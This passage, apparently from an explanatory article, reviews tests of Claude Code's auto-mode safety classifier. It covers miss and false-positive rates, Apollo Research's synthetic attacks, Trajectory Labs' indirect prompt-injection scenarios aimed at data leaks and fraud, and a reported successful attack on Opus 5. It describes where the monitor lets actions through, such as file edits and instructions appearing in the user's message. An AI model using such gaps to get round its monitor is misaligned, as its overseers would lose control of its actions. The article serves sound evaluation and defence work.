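The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it judged. Some of these blocks were repeats, because the study counted each time the agent retried a blocked command. Requests that involved production systems had a lower miss rate than the others (74.7% against 88.1%) but a higher false-positive rate (34.8% against 9.2%). The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks.

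Ji and colleagues say that their miss rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%. Their rate is more useful to someone whose agent does loosely specified maintenance work, especially if files in the project folder control live systems. It would be a poor estimate for ordinary coding, where such cases are probably much less common.

### Attacks before and after changes

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

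Some of that improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had already seen. Apollo also used a held-out set, on which the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one was about 8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%). The changes therefore seem to have helped with unfamiliar attacks too. Anthropic does not report the number of attacks, so we can't calculate a confidence interval.

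### No success in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs ran the test that dealt most directly with prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned it but did not see the 72 scenarios beforehand. Each scenario included an indirect injection designed to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times, and no injection succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

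This is an attack success rate for the whole system, not a miss rate. An attack could fail because the model ignored the injection, because it followed the probe's warning, or because the classifier blocked the harmful action.

The models probably resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves. With permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. If that figure covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, a test with two expected successes would end with none about one time in seven, assuming independent attempts.

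A safeguard's effect is easier to measure on a model that attacks often redirect. In the same evaluation, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Counting each scenario once, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 4% on the true success rate. Counting all 720 attempts would lower the limit to about 0.4%, but only if the attempts were independent. The 4% limit is safer because repeated runs don't add new attacks, and the ten runs of each scenario may usually have ended the same way. The Opus 5 report lists no successes in 129 browser scenarios, which likewise gives a limit of about 2%.

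Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the tests. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so they were not adapted to the models tested. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, writes that in late August an outside researcher reported a successful attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that this attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so the test result and the researcher's report can both be true.

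### Which version a figure describes

Anthropic has changed auto mode since most of these tests. The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists Sonnet 5 as the default. For many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review instead. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it. The block rules have also become more detailed, and one now covers commands that would affect other users' jobs on a shared cluster.

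The classifier might therefore do better or worse on Ji and colleagues' requests today. The misses from file edits would probably remain, because most edits in the project folder still skip the classifier. The exceptions are changes to certain protected files.

Outside researchers can't easily update the figures, because Anthropic doesn't offer the classifier separately. *Ajar* (2026) could test auto mode on an action only if Claude Code's agent proposed it. The agent did not propose all of them, so *Ajar* scored auto mode on fewer actions than the other defences in the study. *Ajar* also found that auto mode allowed every action presented to it when the instruction came in the user's message. The test result for the same action can therefore depend on who appears to have asked for it.

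*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested the official Claude Code program but used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the classifier. Its results therefore apply to auto mode's rules and prompt with a different classifier, not to the system that Anthropic's customers use.

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It says the data in its August post apply specifically to Claude Code.
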